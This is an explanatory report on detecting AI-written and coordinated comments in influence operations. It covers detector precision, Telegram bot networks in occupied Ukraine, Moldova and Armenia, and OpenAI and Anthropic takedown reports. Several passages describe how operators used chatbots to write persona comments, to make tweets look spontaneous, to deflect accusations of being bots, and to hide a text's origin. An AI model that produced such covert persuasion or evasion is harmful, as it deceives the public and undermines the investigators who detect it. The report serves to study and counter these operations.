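Even a very good detector can have poor precision if machine comments are rare. Suppose models wrote 0.5% of the 5.24 million Naver comments, which is 26,200, and humans wrote the other 5,213,800. The table shows how four detectors would perform on these comments. The first two are invented, and the others use the error rates from the XDAC test.

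| Detector | Share of machine comments caught | False positive rate | Machine comments flagged | Human comments flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 98% | 1% | 25,676 | 52,138 | 33% |
| Good, with few false alarms | 98% | 0.1% | 25,676 | 5,214 | 83% |
| XDAC | 99.3% | 2.6% | 26,017 | 135,559 | 16% |
| Plain classifier | 92.1% | 1.2% | 24,130 | 62,566 | 28% |

At a false positive rate of 1%, two out of three flagged comments come from people. Raising the catch rate from 98% to 100% would barely change this, but cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% raises precision to 83%. For the same reason, the plain classifier does better than XDAC here, despite its lower F1. XDAC might do better than the plain classifier with a stricter threshold. Researchers who intend to search millions of comments should compare detectors at a false positive rate of 0.1% or lower. That takes tens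 of thousands of human test comments, because a detector with that rate wrongly flags only about five in 5,000.

A detector's precision depends just as much on the share of comments that are machine-written. If an investigator had used other evidence to find accounts where models wrote half of the comments, the first detector in the table would have a precision of 99%. Machine-text detectors are therefore much more useful for checking suspicious accounts than for searching an entire portal.

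### Why machine wording is not proof of manipulation

Even a perfect detector would flag ordinary people who use chatbots along with any campaign. XDAC was trained only on comments written entirely by a person or entirely by a machine, so it saw none that a person had written and a chatbot had corrected. KoLING suggests that lightly edited text would often escape detection, but people who let a chatbot write the whole comment would not.

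Kim and Lee warn that detectors may misclassify non-native speakers and people who write in dialect, and advise against using them for accusations such as academic misconduct. People unsure of their Korean also have the most reason to ask a chatbot for help. On a portal where readers already look for foreign agents, a "machine-written" label could easily harm them.

The number of machine-written comments is likely to grow as more people use chatbots, even if manipulation does not, so a rise from one election to the next would be hard to interpret without knowing who posted the comments. Even a perfect detector would have missed the best-documented campaigns, because people wrote the NIS's tweets and Zhanggong's cheerful posts, and King Crab's accounts voted on comments that real users had written. KAIST's search for foreign-linked accounts also did not depend on whether a machine had written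 the comments.

Therefore, even if every comment the election study flagged was machine-written, the wording alone does not establish the "artificial intervention" that the study inferred. Evidence about the accounts could establish it, for instance if the flagged comments came from accounts that log in from the same devices.

### Do labels protect readers?

A platform could tell readers which comments look machine-written without judging the intent behind them. In *Forewarned Is Not Forearmed*, Go, Potter and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1,000 American adults, who read news articles on a site resembling Reddit. Go and co-author Yongdae Kim also worked on XDAC.

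The comments under the articles came from one of three sources: people, AI models that wrote independently, or AI models that planned together and divided up roles. In half of the conditions, a detector added a "Likely AI-generated" badge to individual comments. This made six groups of about 167 participants each.

On average, the coordinated comments were no more persuasive than the independent AI comments. But they won over a disproportionate number of readers who initially disagreed, and they reduced the diversity of opinion by 12%.

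| | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 | Reader 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| After independent comments | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| After coordinated comments | 5 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 6 |

The average rises by one point in both cases, but only the coordinated comments bring the readers closer together. A researcher who compared only the averages would miss this effect. The real effect was much smaller than in this example.

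The badges made comments less believable, but they did not reliably reduce how far readers changed their minds. With about 167 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small reduction. It also tested American readers over a short period, and regular readers of Naver might learn to skip comments with a badge. Still, the result fits *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), an experiment with messages about policy issues. According to its introduction, people's ratings of political content are a poor guide to whether it persuades them, which may explain why a label can make a comment less credible without making it less persuasive.

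Mistaken badges also do harm that the experiment did not measure. With the first detector in the base-rate table, Naver would put badges on about 52,000 comments by people and 26,000 by machines. Two real commenters would lose credibility for every machine comment that got a badge, and readers would gain little protection.

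## Automated pro-Russian comments on Telegram in occupied Ukraine

*Digital occupation* (2025), a report by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) and OpenMinds, identified 3,634 automated accounts that left 316,790 comments between January 2024 and April 2025 in Telegram channels serving Russian-occupied Ukraine. OpenMinds is a company that counters foreign influence for clients including the Ukrainian and British governments. The researchers looked for accounts that posted too much or repeated one another, and did not use a machine-text detector.

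Telegram is a messaging app where anyone can run a public channel and let readers comment on its posts. It has no home feed that shows people unfamiliar channels, so a new propaganda channel has to build its own audience, but a comment on an existing channel reaches that channel's readers immediately. People in the occupied regions have few alternatives, because Russia has blocked Ukrainian television and moved residents to Russian telecoms companies. Residents now need a virtual private network to reach Ukrainian sites. The researchers think the comments were meant to make support for the occupation look like the majority view, which could discourage people who disagree from saying so.

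### How the researchers found the accounts

OpenMinds and DFRLab downloaded 2.9 million comments from 110 channels through Telegram's public programming interface. They looked for accounts that posted unusually many comments or kept posting identical ones, especially when other accounts posted them too. The 3,634 accounts they identified had written 96,684 of the comments, about 3%. The researchers then searched for these accounts in an archive of 4,500 other channels and mapped 144 more channels in the occupied regions, which brought the accounts' total comments in those regions to 316,790. The count therefore leaves out bots that never commented in the first 110 channels.

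| Signal | Kind | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Number of comments | Behaviour | An average of 84 a day per account, with a median of 50 |
| Names and usernames | Behaviour | Names changed while usernames, often random strings of letters, stayed the same |
| Posting hours | Behaviour | Much the same as for other commenters |
| Identical comments | Text and coordination | One message appeared 103 times, from different accounts |
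| Length | Text | 120 characters on average, longer than other comments |
| Odd phrasing | Text | Grammatical sentences that made little sense |

The number of comments is the strongest of these signals. On 11 May 2024, the account @nieucqanoberr posted 1,391 comments in 65 channels, or one every 36 seconds for 14 hours, which no person does by typing. The average of 84 comments a day is harder to interpret. Dividing 316,790 comments by 3,634 accounts gives only 87 per account for the whole fifteen months, so either most accounts lasted about a day in the occupied channels or the average includes comments they left elsewhere. @nieucqanoberr, for example, left only 29 of its comments in occupied channels. The researchers also noticed that the accounts that survived tended to post less, probably because Telegram removes the busiest ones. Searching by volume therefore works best on accounts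 that Telegram would have caught anyway.

Searching for copies of one account's comments can reveal other accounts that post the same text. For DFRLab's *How inauthentic accounts exploit Telegram comments to spread anti-Ukrainian narratives* (2024), researchers searched for copies of eleven comments by the busiest account in an earlier dataset. They found 247, posted by 163 accounts, including three of the next four busiest.

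Posting hours, which had helped link suspected accounts to the South Korean spy agency, were useless here. The researchers suspect that the operators scheduled the bots to look like residents. A simpler possibility is that bots commenting under new posts will be active whenever the channels are.

Individual profiles are weak evidence. Few of the accounts had a photo, but real residents of an occupied town have good reasons to hide their face and name. A change of identity is harder to explain. The account "kewalian", which DFRLab had already listed as suspicious in its earlier investigation, used the name Maria Gorbunova in December 2024 and the male-presenting "Xaro. T" by May 2025.

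Nobody had a confirmed list of which accounts were bots, so the researchers could not measure how many residents they had flagged by mistake. They compared the bots with a random sample of comments from accounts they had not flagged, which may include bots they missed. In a simulated Telegram, experimenters know which accounts are bots because they plant them, but the setting is less realistic.

### How much of it did AI write?

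OpenMinds and DFRLab inferred from the phrasing of the comments that the operators used a language model, but did not estimate what share of the comments it wrote. Many comments had correct grammar but absurd meaning or stiff, exaggerated wording, and a few were accidentally anti-Russian. The researchers considered whether a foreign writer could have made these mistakes, but thought that good grammar with muddled meaning pointed to unchecked machine output.

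That guess is reasonable for some of the comments. The same muddle could come from machine translation, or from older software that swaps in alternative phrases, like the program behind the fake letters to the FCC. OpenAI has reported a network that generated Russian and English comments for Telegram, so the technique was in use, but this does not show that these accounts used it.

About a third of the comments (106,598) were unique. This does not measure how many were written by AI, because people also write unique comments, and an operator can generate one comment with a model and paste it a hundred times.

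### What the comments were about and how they fitted the posts

The researchers used software to group the comments by topic, then merged the groups by hand into 69 themes. They labelled 50 comments per theme themselves and sorted the rest with keywords and GPT-4. Criticism of President Volodymyr Zelenskyy and the Ukrainian leadership was by far the largest theme, with 48,044 comments, or 15%. Other themes were much more local, such as the return of the water supply (9,591) and new roads and transport (9,226).

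The same accounts used much the same themes in channels based in Russia, but in different proportions. Praise for Russia was almost twice as common in channels in occupied Ukraine, partly because a separate group of accounts concentrated on them. In early April 2024, comments about repairs to water, gas and electricity and about new jobs started to appear together.

This kind of timing can reveal coordination even if no two comments share a sentence, but it is weaker evidence when major news could also explain a surge. In Russian channels, the bots posted more after the attack on the Crocus City Hall concert venue and during Ukraine's offensive in the Kursk region, when ordinary people also had a lot to say. In channels in the occupied territories, most surges followed the start of a new message, apart from the anniversary of the invasion. At the end of May 2024, for instance, many accounts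 began to thank Putin on behalf of residents. Residents acting on their own would be very unlikely to post the same words in so many channels at once.

Most of the bots left a prepared message and did not answer anyone, which avoided provoking an argument. One exception was @nieucqanoberr, which replied to earlier messages and touched on 40 themes in one day.

By 2025 the bots' comments matched the posts more closely. dev.ua's *Russian bot farms use AI to pretend to be humans* (2025), which summarises an investigation by the newspaper Ukrainska Pravda, describes software that compares each new post with a list of themes, picks the closest one and has the bots post comments adapted to the news. This method fails when no theme is relevant. Under a post about rain in the Moldovan town of Comrat, bots wrote all 13 comments and blamed President Maia Sandu. One of them complained that she "even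 controls the weather to make life worse for the people", according to an OpenMinds study republished by Kyiv Post (2025). Readers can spot such comments as suspicious without statistics, but the same software's comments do not look odd under a post about the war.

### What Telegram showed and what it kept back

Telegram's openness made the investigation possible. Anyone can download the comments in a public channel, and usernames let researchers follow an account from one channel to the next. Even after an account disappears, its comments often remain under the label "deleted", so researchers can see when groups of accounts stopped posting:

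| Date | Accounts that stopped posting | New accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 8–10 April 2024 | 208 | At least 110, around the same time |
| 3 September 2024 | 124 | 159, on 5–6 September |

It is very unlikely that 124 unconnected residents would all stop commenting on the same day and that 159 others would start commenting two or three days later. This timing is good evidence that somebody was replacing lost accounts, and rewording the comments would not hide it.

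DFRLab acknowledged in its 2024 investigation that the accounts may have stopped because Telegram removed them or because their operators abandoned them. Outsiders could not tell which. The researchers also could not get the accounts' IP addresses, device details or phone numbers because, unlike the police in the Druking case, they had no power to demand them.

Downloading comments months later also misses any that channel moderators deleted in the meantime. *Characterizing and Detecting Propaganda-Spreading Accounts on Telegram* (2024) deals with this by combining old messages with messages collected as they appeared, 17.3 million in all from 13 channels. It found coordinated propaganda accounts that sent up to 5% of the messages in some Russian-speaking channels, and a smaller set of pro-Ukrainian accounts.

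European law gives researchers little leverage over Telegram. According to Tech Policy Press, the Digital Services Act's duties to identify and reduce systemic risks do not apply to Telegram because it reports fewer than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Occupied Ukraine, Moldova and Armenia are also outside the EU.

### Who ran the accounts?

OpenMinds and DFRLab call the campaign Russian but name no operator. They note that the comments match the Kremlin's other propaganda in the region, where Russia has set up information ministries and taken control of local media. This establishes a motive and a beneficiary, but not who paid for the accounts. Neither researchers nor journalists obtained anything like the emails that tied South Korean agents to their Twitter passwords.

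OpenMinds had a better argument in Moldova. Of the 462 bots it found there before the September 2025 parliamentary election, 347 had also commented in Russian and Ukrainian channels on subjects unrelated to Moldova. Eight had appeared in channels from occupied Ukraine. A Moldovan party would have had no reason of its own to attack Zelenskyy under Ukrainian news, so local politicians probably did not run the network alone. But a contractor that sold comments to several clients would leave the same overlap, and eight shared accounts are weak evidence of a link to the earlier network.

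It is therefore safe to say that somebody ran these accounts centrally and in Russia's interest. The operators were likely Russian, but it is unknown whether an official gave the orders.

### From occupied Ukraine to Moldova and Armenia

Telegram's removals did not end the activity. Odessa Journal's *How Kremlin bots attacked Moldova on election day* reports that the number of accounts OpenMinds had counted in Moldova rose from 462 to 584 by election day, when those accounts posted 3,797 comments. In 2026, OpenMinds helped DFRLab collect comments before Armenia's June parliamentary election for *How Russian content sought to influence Armenia’s electoral information space* (2026).

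| | Occupied Ukraine | Moldova | Armenia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2024 to April 2025 | July to mid-September 2025 | 20 December 2025 to 1 June 2026 |
| Accounts | 3,634 | 462 | 104 |
| Comments | 316,790 | 62,229 | 13,226 |
| Share of all comments studied | About 3% in the first 110 channels | 12.8% | Under 2% |
| Unique comments | About a third | 95% | Almost all |

The operators clearly moved away from copying, but the table probably exaggerates the change. The researchers selected the accounts in occupied Ukraine partly for posting identical comments, which guarantees a low share of unique ones.

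Carelessness still exposed some of the Moldovan bots. Some comments still had the software's quotation marks around them. One account posted 2,815 comments, 2,620 of them different, under a single post about Sandu's visit to Italy. A search for duplicates would have missed most of these, but counting comments per account would have found them immediately. Another 118 accounts spread links to an AI-generated video attacking Sandu. Links, like retweets, have no wording to vary, and Telegram removed accounts that had posted them all at once.

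The Armenian bots were much quieter. Their 13,226 comments work out at 127 per account over 164 days, fewer than one a day, and plenty of real people comment more than that. DFRLab therefore needed other criteria. It started with accounts that had commented in at least five channels and then looked for several traits:

- **Regularity.** The account was active on more than 80% of the days between its first and last comment. An account that first commented on 1 March, last commented on 20 March and was active on 17 of those 20 days would score 85%.
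- **Fixation.** It mentioned the same party or politician in more than 30% of its comments.
- **Two languages.** It wrote more than 10% of its comments in a second language.
- **Length.** Its comments averaged more than 20 characters.

One extreme value was enough to flag an account, while accounts near the thresholds needed several traits to be flagged. The researchers also looked for comments from different accounts that meant almost the same thing. They used a model to turn each comment into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists using cosine similarity, which has a maximum of 1. They treated pairs scoring 0.85 or more as coordinated.

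Some real people would also meet these criteria. A Russian-speaking Armenian who is furious with Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan might comment every day in five channels, in both languages, and mention him in half the comments. DFRLab reviewed every flagged account by hand and removed those that showed signs of real discussion, such as comments on other subjects. A real person who wrote only about Pashinyan could still stay flagged, and an operator might get a bot through the review by having it also comment on football. The researchers judged that nearly all the comments showed signs of AI writing, but they did not list the signs or report an error rate.

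The bots' effect in Armenia seems to have been small. Their comments drew 14,617 reactions, 5,201 of them negative, and the positive ones came mostly in channels that already took the same position. As with the NIS tweets, reaction counts leave out readers who did not react.

### Other platforms and a much larger claim

Similar accounts operate outside Telegram. The Moscow Times (2025) used Botnadzor, a service that tracks Russia-linked bots, to find fake accounts posing as Ukrainians on pages that the occupation authorities run on VKontakte, Russia's main social network. One account, named "Roman Koshelev", had a profile photo taken from a sports-nutrition channel on Telegram.

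In November 2026, the Ukrainian data-journalism site Texty reported 42,000 automated accounts on Ukrainian YouTube (Romanyshyn, Mikhalkov et al., 2026). These made up about 1% of commenters but had written more than 8 million comments since the full-scale invasion. They were the first to comment on new videos, moved between channels very quickly and repeated themselves. Some promoted channels or mocked Russia, and 68% had left at least one comment that echoed Kremlin propaganda. The journalists think this behaviour still exposes bots as AI improves, though perhaps not all of them.

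According to Komersant, Andrii Kovalenko, who heads Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation, said that Russian bot farms produce more than 67% of the comments under Ukrainian Telegram channels with over a million followers, twice the share in 2024. Nobody can check this figure because no list of the accounts has been published. It is about five times the overall share of bot comments in Moldova, although channels that large are an obvious target, and OpenMinds found 16 Moldovan channels where bots wrote more than half the comments.

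Even if a language model had written every comment in the occupied regions, the 36-second intervals, the name changes and the accounts that vanished and reappeared together would still have existed. But most of the identical comments that helped researchers pick out the 3,634 accounts would have been missing, and researchers might have mistaken the quieter bots for residents.

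## Comment operations found in platform and chatbot records

The Internet Research Agency (IRA) in St Petersburg paid staff to pose as ordinary internet users, some of them as Americans before the 2016 US presidential election. Investigators of this earlier operation could see who paid for the accounts and where the operators logged in, which outside researchers could not see for the accounts in occupied Ukraine.

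Former employees were the first to describe the work of Russia's Internet Research Agency. Lyudmila Savchuk took a job there in early 2015, gave internal documents to journalists and then sued the company. Adrian Chen reported in The New York Times Magazine that year that her quota included 150 to 200 comments on her colleagues' posts. But she wrote for Russian-language blogs and could not list the accounts that posed as Americans.

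Platforms could find linked accounts in their records. In September 2017 Facebook announced that about 470 linked accounts and pages, probably run from Russia, had spent roughly $100,000 on some 3,000 adverts. Some buyers had paid in roubles. Facebook also searched for weaker signs, such as adverts bought through an American IP address by an account with its language set to Russian.

On 16 February 2018 US prosecutors indicted 13 Russians and three companies. The indictment named the operation's funder, Yevgeny Prigozhin, and accused staff of opening payment accounts in the names of real Americans. It also quoted an email in which an employee told a relative that the FBI had "busted our activity". The evidence never went to trial, because the accused stayed out of reach of US authorities and prosecutors dropped the case against two of the companies in 2020. Prigozhin said in 2023 that he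 had founded the agency.

In October 2018, Twitter released the tweets of 3,841 accounts that it attributed to the IRA, which researchers could use as ground truth. But Twitter later moved 228 of them, about 6%, to a separate operation that it linked to Venezuela. Outsiders had little chance of finding this mistake because Twitter had published the accounts' posts but not the login records behind its decision.

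### What an AI company can see

Campaigns that use a commercial chatbot also leave records with the company that runs it. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on their makers' servers, so the companies receive every request and document a user submits and can see when and from where the account connects. OpenAI announced its first bans of covert influence operations in May 2024. One was an Israeli operation that had used AI to write articles and comments for Instagram, Facebook and X, according to Michigan Public (2024).

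An investigation may start when software flags suspicious requests or when a tip comes from outside. Investigators then read the chatbot account's prompts and search public websites for the text the chatbot generated. A match connects that account to the one that posted the comment.

Comparing chatbot records with posted comments can link comments that are worded differently. Suppose an operator asks for 50 differently worded comments praising a minister, and 40 of them appear that evening under one article, each from a different account. A search for duplicates would find nothing, but the AI company has all 50 comments in a single answer. If each comment had a 2% chance of appearing because an ordinary reader wrote the same words, the company would expect one match (50 × 0.02) instead of 40.

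OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network on Telegram and X, who generated seven tweets with one prompt. Investigators found six of them on six different X accounts. None of the accounts that posted the user's batches of English comments had a declared connection to Rybar. OpenAI could not establish how the texts got from the chatbot to the accounts, so the match shows a common source but not who controlled the accounts.

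Chatbot records resemble both platform records and evidence from inside an operation. The server automatically logs a request for 50 comments, but the prompt may also name a client, and the user may paste in a report to their boss. Under the hearsay rule that the Korean courts applied to the NIS files, the log would probably count as a routine record, while the pasted report would be someone's claim about their own work.

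### A marketing firm in the Philippines

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) links a batch of banned ChatGPT accounts to Comm&Sense Inc, a marketing company in the Philippines. The users first had ChatGPT analyse social media posts about Philippine politics and suggest themes for replies. They then asked for large numbers of comments on each theme, in English or Taglish, a mix of English and Tagalog. Most of the comments praised President Bongbong Marcos or criticised Vice-President Sara Duterte.

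The comments were usually no longer than ten words, so a machine-text detector had very little to measure. The prompts revealed much more, because users had ChatGPT draft sales pitches that mentioned the campaign's five TikTok channels promoting the president's agenda. Investigators found the channels, which all posted the same videos with different captions. Dozens of other TikTok accounts, which had posted no videos and followed nobody, had added the generated comments under those videos.

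On Facebook, the comments appeared under news reports by mainstream outlets. The users wrote in their prompts that they wanted to flood the comment sections, but they did not come close. One ABS-CBN News post received about 23,000 comments, of which several hundred were theirs, or about 2% if they posted 500. OpenAI identified thousands of their comments in total. Most had no likes, replies or shares, and none had more than nine.

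The pitches show that a business was selling the service, but OpenAI did not name a client. As in the FCC case, the intermediary's records are better evidence about the intermediary than about whoever paid. After the ban, the operation tried several times to return to ChatGPT. Banning it from ChatGPT does not remove its TikTok and Facebook accounts, and OpenAI did not say whether it had given those platforms a list of them.

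### Posts and replies from the same users

The same report covers an operation, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to write both sides of a conversation. One account, often created for the purpose, would post a comment on TikTok or X, and others would reply. IRA staff had also faked conversations by commenting on one another's posts, but this took a building full of people.

One target was *Reversed Front*, a Taiwanese game about resisting the Chinese Communist Party. The users generated dozens of critical comments about it, then a long article claiming that the game had faced a widespread backlash. Another was Mahrang Baloch, a Pakistani activist who had criticised Chinese investment. Investigators counted 220 generated comments about a video smearing her, and the video displayed 199 comments on TikTok. These totals suggest that the users generated most of the comments viewers saw, though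 matching individual comments would be stronger evidence.

The most revealing text was an internal performance review that the users had ChatGPT write. It explained how they had set up and run the operation, with timelines, target platforms and routine tasks such as logging in to check each account. The accounts' behaviour closely matched this description. One user also claimed to work for the Chinese Propaganda Department, but OpenAI had no independent evidence for this.

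Zhanggong's employees emailed their bosses proof of their work, and the NIS agents reported their tweet totals. Even when a language model writes the comments, somebody still has to account for the work to a boss. If they use a hosted chatbot to write that report, the AI company receives a copy. GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) also mentions a second Chinese operation that used the chatbot to write marketing materials about its work.

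The public response is hard to judge because the operation wrote many of the comments itself and may have bought the likes. Two TikTok videos had 25,000 likes between them, and the main X account's tweets typically received about 10,000 views. OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of category 3 on the Breakout Scale if these figures were genuine, and lower if they were not. Ben Nimmo published the scale, which runs from 1 (lowest impact) to 6, in 2020, before he became an investigator at OpenAI. The Philippine operation was in category 2. Again, OpenAI did not say what it had shared with TikTok or X.

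### Political personas for hire

In spring 2025, Anthropic reported that it had banned a customer who ran an "influence-as-a-service" business, which used Claude to manage more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook for paying clients. The accounts posed as people with political opinions.

Claude wrote the comments and decided when each account would comment, like or share, according to Candid.Technology. The operator kept records of each persona's traits and past interactions, and instructed the accounts to answer with humour or sarcasm if accused of being bots. The business had run at least four campaigns for different clients. These resembled state-run campaigns, but Anthropic did not establish a link to any government.

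King Crab's clicks left records only on Naver's servers, but this operator's plan for likes also passed through an AI company. The records showed that one person controlled the supposedly independent accounts, which outsiders usually have to infer from timing.

Anthropic found that the accounts had interacted with tens of thousands of real users but that none of their posts had gone viral. This would look like a weak result on the Breakout Scale. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* uses the case as an example to argue that the scale works badly for operations that do not need a wide audience. A persona that slowly wins the trust of a few hundred people could matter to a client without ever reaching the news. But the number of interactions does not show that anyone changed their mind.

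### What changed in 2026

Some operators now use hosted chatbots more for planning and reporting than for writing comments. The most detailed case, in OpenAI's February report, involves a single ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025 the user asked for help with a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused to help with the plan, whose first element was to post and amplify negative comments about her.

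About two weeks later, the user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT, and the report listed its hashtags. Investigators searched for an unusual one, which translates as "right-wing symbiont", and found it on X, the blogging service Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv from late October. The posts had almost no audience, and the YouTube videos using the hashtag had at most four views.

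The refusal therefore did not stop the campaign, and the comments left no trace in OpenAI's records. The campaign came to light because the user wanted a better-written report.

Other reports by the same user described a much larger organisation, with 300 operators in one province. In one, the user claimed more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, but said fewer than 150 of the posts had received more than 300 shares or comments, a success rate below 0.3%. The user had little reason to understate the results to a superior, so the low figure is more believable than the boasts elsewhere in the reports, such as the claim that harassment had driven some dissidents to give up.

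In Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, the main change is that operators also use AI to build the machinery around the comments. It covers nine influence operations. In four of them, investigators found networks of fake accounts:

| Who ran it | Target | Fake accounts | Breakout Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| LKM Company, a French advertising agency | Audiences on six continents | About 70 posing as news outlets and over 250 commenters, on X | 2 |
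| BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a Turkish technology company | Malaysian voters | About 1,000 on X | 2 |
| One unidentified person | Kenyan politics | Number not given | 1 |
| One user linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | The Muslim Brotherhood and critics of the UAE's role in Sudan | About 300 | 3 |

The Turkish company used Claude to write the software that controlled its accounts. One request was for a million artificial views for Malaysia's prime minister. The software reported millions of likes and views for another politician, but Anthropic could not check these totals because they came from the operator's own tool.

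The French network's accounts would also have been visible from outside. The operator had created most of the commenting accounts in June and July 2025, and on 11 September that year the network's websites published almost identical articles within three minutes. Outsiders could not easily have seen the instruction to rewrite the same news story with opposite political slants for different audiences.

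The Kenyan case is much smaller but has the clearest evidence of intent. The user repeatedly asked for exactly 50 tweets and told Claude to make them look like spontaneous comments by ordinary people instead of a coordinated campaign. Many of the tweets praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The user also used the same template, word for word, to promote retail brands. The prompt rules out real supporters posting similar things by coincidence, but it does not show whether the minister knew about the campaign.

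Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in November, describes a similar move from simple prompts to systems of several AI agents that work with little supervision. It covers hostile uses of AI in general, so it is not evidence about comments specifically.

More automation has not reliably brought a larger audience. The six Rybar-linked tweets are close to a controlled experiment because one prompt produced them all. The most-viewed tweet had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least-viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827. OpenAI concludes that the audience depended more on the account than on the AI text. Six tweets cannot prove a general rule, but the result is consistent with Nimmo's 2024 remark that AI does not solve the distribution problem.

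OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, covers two operations that looked for an audience outside comment sections. A Russian group ran a fake research centre in Latin America, and an Iranian group placed articles under invented names. The Russian operation was the first OpenAI had rated category 5, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Its operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reported that the centre's local employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

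The Iranian group produced nearly 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists (The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026)) and also posted comments in bulk. The comments portrayed Iran as the victim, blamed American aggression and warned that Israel was an unreliable partner, according to i24NEWS's *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists to place articles* (2026).

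### Tips between companies

Naver reported its suspicions to the police in 2018, but AI companies and social platforms often first share information with each other, because each sees a different part of an operation. Anthropic may see a campaign being prepared but can't follow it once the material is online. A platform has the logins and true view counts, but it doesn't have the prompts.

Several cases depended on such exchanges:

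- In 2024 OpenAI banned accounts that wrote comments for an Iranian operation and shared what it knew. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, then confirmed that an Instagram account belonged to an Iranian network (OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035* (2024)).
- Information also went the other way. A lead from Meta led OpenAI to a user, probably in Russia, who was writing posts for Facebook pages that posed as African news outlets. Meta removed the pages.
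- Anthropic found the Kenyan user because OpenAI had warned it about someone who kept returning to ChatGPT after bans.
- One of the seven invented Iranian journalists, "Michael Harrison", had already appeared in an Iranian campaign that Meta stopped in March 2026, according to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026).

The Kenyan example also shows that a ban by one company achieves little, because the banned user can switch to a competitor. Sharing information about banned users helps only if the competitor also looks for them and acts on the warning.

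The companies share less information with outsiders than with one another. Anthropic published a sample of the French network's websites and made the full list available separately. A journalist can use these to confirm that the sites exist and look alike, but not to confirm the link to the advertising agency, which rests partly on account data that Anthropic holds.

### Slips that readers can see

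In 2023 Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer of Indiana University found an AI-run network on Twitter without help from an AI company. They searched for the phrase "as an AI language model", with which ChatGPT often began its refusals. Many of the accounts that had posted it belonged to people sharing the chatbot's answers, but others belonged to a botnet whose operators had posted some refusals by accident. The botnet's 1,140 accounts promoted cryptocurrency and a few dubious websites, including fox8.news, which gave the botnet its name.

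The accounts posted machine-written text and replied to one another. The machine-text detectors that Yang and Menczer tested could not reliably tell these accounts from people. The accidental refusals were therefore a lucky clue, which a slightly more careful operator would have filtered out.

Operators still make mistakes that expose them, but the mistakes have become subtler. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that an article on a Ghanaian news site contained garbled sentences because somebody had removed ChatGPT's long dashes, apparently to hide where the text came from. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes users who wrote comments to promote a supposed research institute in Israel and told ChatGPT to hide any sign that they were Russian. The institute's website, which they had not written with ChatGPT, called Germany's "traffic-light coalition"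 the "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for traffic light.

The clue came from poor translation, not AI writing. A better model would have removed it, and the comments themselves contained nothing similar. Such mistakes can still start an investigation, but their absence is no evidence that a campaign is genuine. People can also easily post a refusal message as a joke, so the phrase that exposed fox8 would now be a poor search term.

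### What the companies leave out

AI companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel, not as typical misuse, so readers can't use them to estimate how common comment campaigns are or which countries run most of them. A rise in published cases could mean more campaigns or more investigators. The companies also publish no false positive rate, so readers can't tell how many people they banned by mistake. A party volunteer who asks for ten versions of a slogan, for example, may look much like a small campaign.

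The companies that report these operations also have their own interests. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes one group of users who generated comments blaming data centres for higher electricity prices. OpenAI needs data centres, and it benefits if people associate opposition to them with China. The report acknowledges that the operators were exploiting existing concerns and that the posts received little or no engagement. The prompts in simplified Chinese and the matching posts on X are reasonable evidence that the operation existed, but not that other critics of data centres are fake.

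The report's evidence is weaker for some X accounts that falsely claimed somebody had stolen their ChatGPT data. None of them seems to have posted text from OpenAI's models. OpenAI linked them to a second group of Chinese users because the accounts repeatedly interacted. Its examples include a repost and several accounts quoting the same tweet within a few hours, a far longer window than the one minute Keller and colleagues allowed for shared retweets. The accounts were created in late 2025 and had very few followers, which makes the link more plausible, and X suspended them independently. But OpenAI was judging accounts that had attacked it, and no outsider had access to X's login records.

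The largest gap is comments written with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, so the text never passes through an AI company's servers. The Chinese user's reports mentioned tests of two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, although OpenAI could not confirm this.

In June 2025 the security expert Bruce Schneier expected malicious users to run their models locally within a year, which would keep their activity out of chatbot companies' records (Schneier, 2025, *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*). That was too pessimistic, since operators were still using ChatGPT and Claude for comments in the summer of 2026. Some used ChatGPT to criticise American AI. OpenAI could not explain why they had not chosen a Chinese model, though convenience may be the reason.

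But AI company records cover only operations that used a hosted model, so they can't be used to count those that had already switched to running models on their own computers. Switching is easiest for the best-funded operations, which can afford the computers and staff. Small firms and careless officials are therefore likely to turn up in these records more often than the most capable services.

If the operators in these cases had generated every comment with an open-weight model on a private computer, the AI companies would have had no comments to match with public posts. The operators would still have had to log in to their fake accounts, and investigators could have found drafts and instructions on a seized computer. An AI company would have seen the work reports only if somebody had used its hosted chatbot to polish them.

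## Experiments on detecting coordinated AI accounts

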